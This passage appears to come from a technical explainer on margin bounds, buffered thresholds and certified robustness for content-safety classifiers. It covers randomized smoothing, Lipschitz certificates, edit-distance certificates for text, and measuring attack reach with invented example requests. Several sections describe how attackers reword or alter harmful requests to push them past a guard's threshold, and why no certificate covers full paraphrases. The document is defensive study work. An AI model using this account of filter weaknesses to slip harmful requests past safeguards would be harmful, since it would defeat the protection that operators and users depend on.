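With 100,000 examples and γ = 0.2, the complexity term is 10/√100,000, or 3.16 percentage points. At 95% confidence, the last term is √(ln 20 / 200,000), or 0.39 points. Together they add about 3.5 points to the share of training examples with margins below 0.2. If that share is 2%, the error on new data is at most about 5.5%. A second version of the bound computes the complexity from the actual training inputs instead of averaging over possible ones. It adds about 4.5 points because Cortes and colleagues give it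 a larger confidence term.

The complexity term, 10/√n, shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, n. Reducing it to 0.1 percentage points (0.001) requires 100 million examples.

Some of this cost comes from the standard proof. When every training margin is above γ, Larsen and Schalburg show that the error is at most a constant multiple of

ln(eγ²n) / (γ²n) + ln(e/δ) / n.

The theorem gives the rate of improvement but does not specify the constant, so an operator cannot get a usable figure from it. If the constant were 1, the first part would be 0.23 points at 100,000 examples and would fall to 0.1 points at about 256,000. If the constant were 10, reaching 0.1 points would take about 3.2 million examples. An earlier lower bound by Grønlund and colleagues shows that no general bound based only on the margin, the share of small margins and the number of examples can improve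 at a faster rate.

### Rare harm and the miss rate

Even a small bound on overall error can do little to limit the miss rate. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that allows everything has an error rate of 0.01%. The bound of 0.1 points that took 100 million examples is ten times as large, so a classifier could satisfy it and still miss every harmful request. To guarantee a miss rate below 1%, the bound on overall error would have to be below one in a million, and getting the standard complexity term that low would take 100 trillion examples.

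If the training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the overall error is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so neither rate can be more than twice the bound on overall error. In the linear case with 100,000 examples, this limits the miss rate to about 7% if no training margin is below 0.2. The limit holds in deployment only if harmful requests there resemble those in training.

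Cao and colleagues instead bound the error for each class separately, using only that class's examples and margins. For a bound on the miss rate, n becomes the number of harmful training examples. With γ fixed at 0.2, 1,000 such examples give a complexity term of 32 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes a million. A held-out test can support a limit of 1% with as few as 299 harmful cases. A margin bound needs far more examples because it has to hold for every classifier that training might have produced, whereas the test result has to hold for only one.

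### From voting to deep networks

Researchers developed margin bounds to explain why some very large models predict well. In 1998, Peter Bartlett showed that the error of a neural network with wide training margins can depend on the size of its weights instead of their number. A network with more weights than training examples could therefore still have a meaningful error guarantee.

In the same year, Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee applied the idea to boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers by a weighted vote. Each round of training adds another classifier, which by older measures of complexity should eventually increase the error on new data. In experiments, that error often kept falling even after the combined classifier had stopped making mistakes on the training data. Schapire and his colleagues explained this by the margin of the vote, which is the weight behind the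 correct answer minus the weight behind the wrong one. A vote of 55% to 45% for the correct answer has a margin of 0.1, and a vote of 90% to 10% has a margin of 0.8. Later rounds can widen the margins, and the bound does not depend on the number of classifiers.

Margin bounds for both linear and voting classifiers have since become nearly as tight as possible. According to Larsen and Schalburg, Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first margin bounds for linear classifiers in 1999. A 2025 bound for linear classifiers has the best possible dependence on the margins and the amount of data. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) does the same for votes among a finite set of classifiers, except possibly when the number of training examples is extremely large.

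Deep networks are harder because they pass the input through many layers, each of which can stretch it. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a network's error is at most M_γ plus a term of the order of

‖X‖ × S × ln W / (γn),

apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a confidence term. ‖X‖ is the combined length of the training inputs, which grows like √n, and W is the largest width of any layer. S is the spectral complexity of the network:

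S = (Π ρ_i × s_i) × (Σ (b_i / s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The spectral norm s_i is the most that layer i's weight matrix can stretch any input, and ρ_i is the steepest slope of the fixed function that follows it. The product of s_i and ρ_i across all layers is an upper limit on the steepness of the whole network. The second factor corrects for how far the weights are from a reference chosen in advance, and b_i is the sum of the row lengths of the difference for layer i.

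Rescaling the network's output changes the spectral complexity and the margin by the same factor, so dividing the complexity by the margin cancels the effect. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes this normalization as critical to a valid bound.

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether normalized margins track the difficulty of a task. They trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but the normalized margins were clearly smaller with random labels. The normalized margins were much larger on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10. The network's steepness kept growing during training after the gap between training and test error had leveled off, and dividing by the margins removed this growth. These results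 are good evidence that normalized margins can rank some tasks by difficulty, but the ranking can be correct even when the bound itself is large.

The layers' combined factor usually isn't small for deep networks. Five layers that can each double the length of an input have a combined factor of 32, and ten have a factor of 1,024. Since the bound falls with the square root of n, the number of training examples, offsetting the extra factor of 32 from the five added layers takes about 1,000 times as much data.

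### The objection to uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse as the number of training examples, n, grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until 99% of the examples had a score margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.43), while the bounds from Bartlett and colleagues and from another group grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, ten times as much data would cut the test error by almost two-thirds and make the bounds nearly five times as large. The bounds grew because the weights grew with the training set, and the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. The networks were trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

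A better measure of the weights might have fixed this, but Nagarajan and Kolter also built examples in which no measure could. In one, each input contains a few informative numbers and many random ones. A linear classifier trained on these inputs learns the informative part along with some noise from its particular training set. This noise has almost no effect on new data, so the classifier is accurate. But if the signs of all the random numbers in the training set are reversed, the classifier gets every altered example wrong, even though the altered set was just as likely to occur as the original.

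Two-sided uniform convergence requires training error and true error to be close for every learned classifier on every typical data set. The altered set is typical, but the classifier has an error of 100% on it and nearly 0% on new data. The best possible bound of this kind is therefore close to 100%, even if it covers only the accurate classifiers that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a wide two-layer network trained to distinguish points on two spheres with radii of 1 and 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified every point, even with about 60,000 of them.

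*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) attributes a weaker argument to Nagarajan and Kolter, that a class fixed in advance contains models that memorize noise. Removing those models from the class would answer that argument but not their actual one.

The paper acknowledges that its result has limits. It does not rule out one-sided bounds, and an operator needs only one side, because nobody is harmed if the true error is lower than the training error. According to the paper, however, existing tools are hard to make purely one-sided, and even PAC-Bayesian bounds, which usually appear in one-sided form, fail in its examples. The result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit penalties on large weights. The step from constructed examples to deep networks in general is a conjecture.

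One reply is to prove a bound for a modified network instead. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) reports that Dziugaite and Roy obtained error bounds below 100% in 2017 for networks with randomised weights, and that Zhou and colleagues did so in 2019 for compressed networks. Nagarajan and Kolter object that such a bound does not explain why the original network predicts well. Their objection matters less to an operator, who could deploy the modified network and keep the guarantee if that network is accurate enough.

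Other work seeks better bounds for the network as trained. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds* replaces norm limits fixed in advance with quantities that one can compute and optimize after training a transformer, the type of network behind language models. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) exploits low-rank weight matrices, which have fewer independent directions than their size allows. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes evidence that low rank appears more in the features a network learns than in its weights, and derives a bound that adapts to those features. This bound can be exponentially smaller than a typical spectral bound, but typical spectral bounds are so loose that it may still be too large to be useful.

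Researchers still disagree about how far this work has progressed. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls norm and spectral bounds vacuous at practical scale, meaning they guarantee nothing. But *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title claims non-vacuous bounds for deep networks without modifying the trained models, and another that calls many measures of generalization fragile. Theorists have also questioned a result that seemed to show the spectral norms were unavoidable. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) points out that the worst case behind it is a network one unit wide with a one-dimensional input, which reflects the size of the output more than the richness of the function class.

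If the bound for a content-safety classifier is vacuous, the operator has to rely on held-out tests to estimate the error, which may still be low. A linear probe is an exception, because it is a linear classifier in the main model's representation space. The linear bounds apply directly to the probe if the main model was fixed beforehand and never saw the probe's training examples, with margins measured relative to the length of the activation vectors. The operator still needs very many harmful examples to get a useful limit on the miss rate.

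### A trained margin and a shifted threshold

If an operator lowers the threshold by a buffer b after training, each harmful example's margin grows by b and each harmless example's margin shrinks by b. The theorem holds for every classifier in the class, so it also covers the shifted one, but with margins measured from the new threshold.

The table shows the effect of a buffer of 1 in the worked example when γ is 0.5, half the training examples are harmful, and the training set is large enough to match the two bell curves.

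| | Threshold 2 (learned boundary) | Threshold 1 (buffer of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples with margin below 0.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Harmless examples with margin below 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| All examples with margin below 0.5 | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Complexity term | unchanged | unchanged |
| Confidence term | unchanged | unchanged |
| Miss rate | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.3% | 15.9% |

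The complexity term stays the same because adding a fixed number to every score does not help a class match coin flips. If the operator picks the buffer by looking at the training data, the class has to include every buffer the operator considered. For the linear classifier with buffers of up to 0.1, this raises the complexity term by at most a tenth, from 3.16 to 3.48 points.

The buffer more than doubles the share of small margins, so the bound on overall error gets worse. The bound on the miss rate improves, but the bound on the false-alarm rate worsens by much more. Blocking everything would give every harmful example a very large margin and eliminate misses, but it would also leave no usable service.

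Training for wider margins, unlike adding a buffer, can move the two groups apart. Suppose retraining raised the average harmful score from 4 to 5 without widening either curve, and put the learned boundary at 2.5. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate would both be 0.6%. With the original classifier, a buffer of 0.5 gives the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 6.7%.

Cao and colleagues proved that if a two-class network classifies all its training examples correctly, adding a constant to its scores takes as much margin from one class as it gives to the other. Moving the threshold has the same effect, so it changes only how the classes share the total margin, which training determines.

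They also worked out the best way to split the margin between the classes when the aim is to limit the average of the two error rates. Each class's margin should be proportional to n_j^(−1/4), where n_j is its number of training examples. With 5,000 harmful examples, 80,000 harmless ones and a total margin of 0.4, the harmful class should get 0.267 and the harmless class 0.133. In the linear case, this lowers the complexity term for misses from 14.1 points under an even split to 10.6, and raises the term for false alarms from 3.5 to 5.3. The theory thus gives some support for a buffer when harmful training examples are scarce, even if nobody attacks the system.

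That support depends on the aim. Cortes and colleagues object that their own results for overall error conflict with the margins Cao and colleagues recommend. The complexity term in the Cortes bound is proportional to √(n₁/γ₁² + n₂/γ₂²). With the same examples and the same total margin, it is smallest when the harmful class gets a margin of 0.114 and the harmless class gets 0.286. This moves the threshold towards the harmful examples, whereas a buffer would move it away from them. The theory does not determine which aim is right, so the operator has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, as under the cost rule.

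An experiment by Cao and colleagues offers a rough comparison of the two approaches. They trained networks to recognize 200 categories of small pictures, with 100 times as many training examples for the most common category as for the rarest. Ordinary training gave an error of 66.2%. Training for wider margins on the rarer categories reduced it to 64.0%. Giving the rarer categories more weight late in training, which Cao and colleagues say mostly readjusts the boundary, reduced it to 64.6%. Using both methods reduced it to 62.5%. The late reweighting also changes the network's features slightly, so it is not the same as moving a threshold, and picture recognition differs greatly from content moderation. Still, the gains were close to additive, which suggests that wider trained margins and a better-placed boundary contribute separately.

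One part of the theoretical case for a buffer still holds, but only for harmful requests. Suppose the ramp in the proof starts to fall at a margin of r instead of zero and reaches 0 at r + γ. The same steps then limit the share of new harmful requests that score less than r above the threshold, which are the requests that an attack with a reach of r could get past it. In the worked example with a reach of 1, they make up 15.9% of harmful requests at a threshold of 2 and 2.3% at a threshold of 1. An operator can estimate these shares more easily from held-out cases. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove bounds of nearly the standard size for networks whose inputs an attacker may alter within a stated set. But an operator can't determine r from margins on the unaltered training examples.

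## When a margin withstands an attack

The margin bound holds if the training examples and the new inputs are independent draws from one source, the labels are correct, and the engineer fixed the model class before looking at the data. Someone who alters a harmful request to get it past the classifier breaks only the first condition. The altered request is not an independent draw from the original source, because the attacker chose it, perhaps after watching how the classifier responded to earlier attempts. The model class is unchanged, and the label is still correct because the request is still harmful. If the alteration removed the harm, the classifier should let the request through.

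This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the error only on inputs from the original source. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, point out that a classifier can generalize well even if some inputs fool it, as long as those inputs have little total probability under the data distribution. Suppose a classifier misses only one in a million of the harmful requests that people ordinarily write. Any held-out test would show an excellent miss rate, but an attacker who learns to write the kind of request it misses, and sends only those, gets through every time. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, observe that such inputs rarely turn up by chance but take relatively little computation to find.

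### Margin against reach

An operator who cannot assume anything about where the inputs come from can still ask how far an attacker can move the score. Let s(x) be the score of a request x, let τ be the threshold, and let B(x) be the set of all versions of the request that the attacker is able to produce. The reach of the attack on that request is

r(x) = max over x′ in B(x) of s(x) − s(x′).

The lowest score the attacker can get is therefore s(x) − r(x). The system blocks every version of the request exactly when this lowest score is still at or above τ, which rearranges to

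s(x) − τ ≥ r(x).

The left side is the margin in score space. A blocked request stays blocked under every permitted alteration exactly when its margin is at least the attack's reach. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) prove this condition in *CivicBench* for detectors of AI-generated political video, and they also measure the reach of actual attacks on those detectors. They note that the condition holds for any detector when stated in score units.

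They prove a matching condition for framing, their term for altering harmless content to get it blocked. Harmless content stays unblocked only if its margin is strictly greater than the reach, because the system blocks content whose score equals the threshold.

A buffer of b adds b to the margin of every harmful request and does not change the reach. Whether the buffer is large enough depends on the reach for each request, so the average reach can be misleading. Suppose attackers in the worked example can lower the scores of half the harmful requests by 2 and cannot lower the others at all. The average reach is then 1, but with a buffer of 1 the miss rate is 8.0%, compared with 2.3% if the reach were 1 for every request.

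Running an attack gives only a lower bound on the reach, because another altered version of the request may score lower than the one the attack found. To be sure that a request stays blocked, the operator needs an upper bound, which has to be derived from the mathematics of the classifier.

### The reach of small changes to a linear score

For a linear classifier, one can compute the reach exactly. Suppose the score is w · x and the attacker can change each coordinate of the input by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every coordinate that has a positive weight by ε and raises every coordinate that has a negative weight by ε. Each coordinate then lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight, so

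reach = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|),

where d is the number of coordinates.

More generally, if ε limits the size of the change in some norm, the reach is ε times the dual norm of the weights. The dual norm is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. It equals the sum of the absolute values of the weights when the limit applies to each coordinate, and the Euclidean length of the weights when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change.

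The linear classifier discussed earlier had weights of Euclidean length 1, and training margins of 0.2 gave it a usable error bound. Suppose its inputs have 1,024 coordinates and an attacker can change each one by 0.01. If the weight is spread evenly, each weight is 1/32 in absolute value and the absolute weights add up to 32. The attacker can then shift the score by 0.32, which is enough to flip the decision on a harmful input with a margin of 0.2. If a single coordinate had all the weight, the attacker could shift the score by only 0.01. The error bound is the same in both cases because it depends on the Euclidean length of the weights, not on how they are spread.

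Testing with random noise does not reveal this. If each coordinate moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the score would typically change by about 0.01, which is 1/32 of the reach. An engineer who relied on such a test would conclude that a margin of 0.2 was about twenty times as wide as necessary.

A change of 0.01 is about a third of the size of a typical coordinate, which is about 0.03 for an input of length 1. But the attacker doesn't need to change any coordinate by much, because 1,024 small changes all push the score in the same direction.

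A buffer of 0.12 would raise the margin from 0.2 to 0.32, just enough to match the reach. Harmless inputs 0.2 below the learned boundary would still be 0.08 below the new threshold. If the attacker could change each coordinate by 0.02, the reach would be 0.64. The harmful and harmless inputs nearest the boundary are 0.4 apart, so any threshold low enough to block all the altered harmful inputs would also block those harmless ones. A buffer can stop an attack without blocking harmless content only if the reach is smaller than the gap between the two groups.

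### Certificates from a limited slope

The reach of an attack on a deep network has no such formula, but one can sometimes prove an upper bound on it. The Lipschitz constant L of a score is the fastest rate at which the score can change anywhere:

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

If the attacker can move the input by at most ε, the reach is at most Lε, so the decision cannot flip within a distance of margin / L. This distance, the certified radius, is a certificate because it covers every change up to that size, including changes nobody has tried. Sokolić and colleagues proved the same inequality using the steepest slope nearby, whereas L is the steepest slope anywhere.

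An operator can use this to choose the buffer. If the buffer is Lε, the system blocks every version of a request altered by at most ε, as long as the original scored at or above the learned boundary. In the worked example, a score with L = 2 and alterations of up to 0.5 would need a buffer of 1, which blocks 15.9% of harmless requests. Halving L would halve the buffer to 0.5 and reduce that share to 6.7%, if the two bell curves stayed where they were.

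It is hard to find a value of L that is both correct and small. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing L exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for large networks. Researchers therefore use the product over the layers instead, as in the spectral bound. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) warns that this product can be very loose and make the certified radius extremely small.

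The alternative is to build a network whose constant is known. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, meet this condition. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to obtain them. An engineer can penalize departures from orthogonality during training, which brings the matrices close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee that they are, or compute the weights from unconstrained numbers with a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix. Hu and colleagues use a third method, a training procedure that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

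A small constant is not enough without wide score margins, so the training objective also has to widen them. Brau and colleagues say that a network trained without regard to margins may be certifiable but useless, because its certificates are correct but close to zero. Wide score margins are also not evidence of robustness if the constant is unknown.

A certificate proves that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier confidently rates a harmful request as harmless, a certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every similar request. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which it has a certificate of a given radius. *LiST* points out that the true accuracy under attack is never below certified accuracy and never above the accuracy against any attack actually tried. An operator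 who has both numbers therefore has a lower and an upper bound on the true accuracy.

Language models have a further problem because they are transformers, and Brau and colleagues explain that a transformer's attention layers have no Lipschitz constant. Attention computes the weight of each word by multiplying the representations of words with one another. The input therefore helps set the weights applied to it, and the slope has no upper limit. Attention can be replaced with a similar operation that has a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

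It is also hard to bound how far an attack can move a linear probe's score. The bound is easy to compute if we know how far the attacker can move the activations. But the attacker changes the text, and the main model, with all its attention layers, determines how far the activations move.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate without knowledge of the classifier's internals. The method makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common verdict. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible version of the method's guarantee for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

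Suppose the classifier rates a noisy copy as harmful with probability p, and p is above one half. The smoothed verdict then stays "harmful" under any change to the input with a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

The proof looks for the classifier that would be most vulnerable to a given change. Among all classifiers that rate the noisy copies of the original input as harmful with probability p, the worst is a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to the change. Moving the input by a distance t lowers the probability of "harmful" under that classifier to

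Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t / σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.5 can lower the probability from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of length 1 can lower it to 63%. The worst-case probability reaches 50% at length 1.16, where the certificate ends. p alone cannot establish a larger radius, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same p would give a different verdict.

The smoothed classifier can also have a buffer. Cohen and colleagues mention a later, more general result that Φ⁻¹(p) is a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. If the system blocks an input whenever p, the probability of "harmful", is at least c, the certified radius becomes σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(c)). Lowering c from 50% to 10% in the example extends the radius from 1.16 to 1.80. Every other blocked input gains the same 0.64, but the system also blocks every harmless input that the classifier rates as harmful in at least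 10% of its noisy copies.

The operator can only estimate p by classifying a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Establishing with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes 299 copies if all of them are classified as harmful. The same calculation gave the minimum of 299 harmful test cases, but here the operator must run the classifier 299 times for every request. With 10,000 copies, all classified as harmful, the certified radius would grow only from 1.16 to 1.72.

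The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. The table shows results on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each.

| Method | Certified radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
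| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 3 | 44% | 12% |

Hu and colleagues improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by about 8 percentage points over an earlier Lipschitz network, and their results kept improving as they widened the networks. The 2019 smoothing result at that radius is still higher, but it holds only with high probability and takes many runs per picture, while LipNeXt takes one. With either method, certified accuracy is far below the accuracy of image classifiers that aren't under attack. The figures also come from tasks with 1,000 categories, so they would not carry over to a classifier that only separates harmful content from harmless.

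### Margin bounds that include the attack

A certificate covers one input at a time. To bound the error on new inputs that an attacker will alter, one can build the attack into the margin theorem by scoring each training example on its worst version in B(x), the set of permitted alterations, rather than on the original. The premise about the source then holds again, because the original requests are still independent draws from one source and the alteration is now part of how the theorem counts errors. It holds only if B(x) is fixed in advance and the attacker stays within it.

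The richness term changes too. It becomes the adversarial Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in the class can match coin flips when an attacker has altered every input to suit that classifier. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked it out for linear classifiers whose coordinates an attacker can change by up to ε. If the Euclidean length of the weights is at most W, then

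adversarial complexity ≤ ordinary complexity + ε × W × √d / √n.

The added term is ε × W × √d, the largest reach that the attack can have against any classifier in the class, divided by √n. The attack subtracts the same reach from the margin of every training example, so the coin flips all multiply a single number. The sum of n coin flips is typically about √n in size, and dividing it by n gives the factor of 1/√n.

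With 1,024 coordinates, changes of 0.01 and 100,000 examples, the added term is 0.32/√100,000. At γ = 0.2, it raises the complexity part of the error bound from 3.16 to 4.17 percentage points, a modest increase that more data would shrink. The attack's reach of 0.32 stays the same with more data, and it has a far larger effect through the other part of the bound. A training example needs a margin of at least 0.52 before the attack to count as having a margin of at least 0.2 after it. Few examples may have a margin that large, in which case the bound is useless regardless of the number of examples.

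Yin and colleagues also proved that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as the ordinary one and at least a fixed fraction of the added term. Growth with √d is therefore unavoidable for this class of classifiers. This growth disappears if the engineer limits the sum of the absolute weights instead of their Euclidean length. That sum also determines the reach, so limiting it helps with both parts of the bound. In experiments on the handwritten digits of MNIST, they found that penalizing the sum during training could reduce the error on new data under attack.

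Extending the theorem to deep networks took until 2022. The usual proofs deal with a network one layer at a time and treat the training inputs as fixed while they do so. Under attack, the worst version of an input depends on all the layers together, so changing one layer changes the inputs as well. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, the published version of that first proof, get around this by comparing two similar networks at a single altered input chosen to suit the comparison. Apart from constants, their bound is

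(B + ε) × h × √(l × ln l) × (M₁ × M₂ × … × M_l) / √n,

where B is the limit on the size of the inputs, h the width of the network, l the number of layers and M_j the limit on the size of the weights in layer j.

The factor h is a weakness because it makes the bound proportional to the width. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues, removes this factor. Width and dimension enter its bound directly only through a logarithm. The bound has the same form as the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues, except that it uses the length of the altered inputs instead of the original ones. For inputs of length 1 with 1,024 coordinates and changes of up to 0.01 per coordinate, the altered length is at most 1.32, so the bound grows by about a third, as in the linear case.

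Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard and robust generalization have nearly identical complexity. Their bounds for the two are nearly identical, but both contain the product of the layers' stretching factors, which makes spectral bounds very loose for deep networks. Two loose upper limits can be equal even when the real errors are not, and in practice the errors differ a great deal. In 2018, Madry and colleagues trained a network on attacked versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified nearly all the training pictures correctly but only 47% of new ones. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of new pictures correctly. Later methods narrowed the gap under attack, with roughly 80% of training pictures and 60% of new ones classified correctly.

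### Why robustness can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues studied a model simple enough to solve and found one reason for the gap. In the model, two groups of inputs form round clouds in d dimensions, centered on opposite points. Each coordinate of the centers is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is larger, on the order of d^(1/4). A single coordinate is therefore weak evidence of an input's group, but all the coordinates together separate the groups well.

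In this model, a classifier that uses a single training example as its weights reaches 99% ordinary accuracy, regardless of the number of dimensions, d. When an attacker can change each coordinate by ε, a classifier that averages its training examples needs about ε² × √d of them to reach 99%, up to a constant factor. This holds as long as ε is neither very small nor above ¼. If d grows a hundredfold and ε stays the same, the required number of examples grows tenfold.

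If a linear score's weights are copied from one example, they contain that example's noise in every coordinate. On ordinary inputs, this noise mostly cancels out because it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. An attacker's changes line up with the weights, noise included, so all the noise adds to the reach. Averaging over n examples reduces the noise by a factor of √n, which also reduces the reach.

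Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can do much better. With fewer than about ε² × √d / ln d examples, every learning algorithm has an error under attack of almost one half, about the same as a classifier that gives every input the same answer. In the proof, the attacker applies one fixed change to every input in a group, without looking at the classifier. An operator therefore cannot rely on secrecy alone, because a change that shifts all harmful requests in the same direction can get them past the classifier even if the attacker has never tested it there.

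The result depends on the data, however. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to resist an attack, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs no more than it would without an attack, because rounding removes small changes. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this explains why robust classifiers reach about 90% on MNIST, whose pictures are almost entirely black and white. Harmful requests to a chatbot fit neither model, so the theory can't be used to estimate how many more of them a robust guard would need. These requests are already scarce, so any increase would be hard to meet.

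### What counts as a small change to a request

Every guarantee so far depends on a stated set of permitted changes. Brau and colleagues describe this as having to commit to a definition of "small". For images, a limit on the change to each pixel is reasonable, because an image changed within that limit looks the same to a person. Researchers have tried several definitions for text, but each leaves out most of the ways a person can rewrite a request.

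One choice is to let the attacker replace words with similar ones. *S-GBT* (2026) allows any or all of the words in a request to change at once, each to one of its nearest neighbors within a set distance in an embedding space. In this space, a model represents words as points, with words used in similar ways close together. If each word in a 20-word request can stay the same or change to one of eight substitutes, there are about 12 billion billion versions, and a certificate has to cover them all without checking each one. Neighbors aren't always synonyms, so some versions may mean something else.

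Another measure of an attack's size is the number of words it changes. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies that a classifier's decision stays the same if the attacker replaces no more than a set number of words, whatever the new words are. This measure compares texts position by position, so it doesn't cover versions with words added or removed. Edit distance covers these too, because it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

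*AdaptDel* (2025) certifies edit distance by a form of smoothing that deletes words at random instead of adding noise. A short argument shows how large such a certificate can be. Suppose the method deletes each word with probability q and classifies what remains, and suppose the attacker has made k edits. With probability q^k, the random deletion removes every word that the edits touched, and what remains is the same as it would have been without them. The edits can therefore lower the probability of a "harmful" verdict by at most 1 − q^k. If that probability was p, and the system blocks a request when it is at least c, the request stays blocked as long as

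p − (1 − q^k) ≥ c.

| Share of words deleted | Edits certified, blocking at 50% | Edits certified, blocking at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 20 |
| 95% | 13 | 43 |

The table uses p = 0.99. A lower threshold more than triples the number of certified edits in the last two rows, so a buffer helps there. But deleting 90% of a 50-word request leaves about five words, and a ten-word request would shrink to about one. After that much deletion, few harmful requests would still look harmful to a classifier 99% of the time. This is a reason to adapt the deletion rate to the input, as *AdaptDel* does.

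These certificates take a lot of computation because the classifier has to run on many shortened copies of a request. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes "proxy" certificates that take less computation, with marginal guarantees, which hold on average and not for each input separately. It also uses the symmetry of edit distance. A guard sees only the altered request, but the same number of edits that produced it can turn it back into the original. If the attacker can only insert words, the guard has to consider which words to delete.

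Edit distance is still a poor measure of difference in meaning. In the earlier question about checking a server for open ports, changing whose server it is takes one edit. "Which services on this machine accept connections from outside?" is a request for nearly the same information as the original, but it is nine edits away because the two questions have nine words each and none in common. A certificate wide enough to cover this paraphrase would also cover the change of owner and every other possible nine-word request, so the classifier would have to give them all the same verdict.

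No radius solves this, because the rewordings that keep a request harmful don't form a ball around it in any of these distances. They include texts that are far apart and exclude some that are very close to the request. A certificate for six edits rules out every attack that makes six edits or fewer. Against someone who rewrites the whole request, the margin must still be at least the reach, but nobody can yet prove an upper bound on the reach. The operator has to estimate it by attacking the classifier, and the estimate will be too low if a stronger attack exists than those tried.

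## Measuring how far attacks move the score

To estimate the reach, an operator starts with harmful requests not used to train the classifier. The operator scores each request unaltered and subtracts the threshold to get its margin, then attacks the request at several strengths and records how far the score falls each time. For images, strength can be a limit on the change to each pixel. For text, it can be the number of words changed or the number of attempts. At a given strength, the system still catches the share of all harmful requests whose scores fall by no more than their margins.

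The table applies this to five invented requests and a threshold of 2.

| Request | Score | Margin | Fall at strength 1 | Fall at strength 2 | Fall at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| B | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| E | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Without an attack, the system catches requests A, B, C and D. It still catches all four at attack strength 1, but it misses D at strength 2 and misses B, C and D at strength 4. D has a wider margin than B or C but fails before them because the attack moves its score much farther. A buffer of 1 lowers the threshold to 1, so the system would catch A, B and C even at strength 4.

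The operator should also attack requests that the system already misses, such as E. A test limited to blocked requests can't show that a threshold of 1 would catch E at strengths 1 and 2. The attack should continue after the score falls below the threshold. If it stops there, the recorded fall is too small to show which lower threshold would have caught the request.

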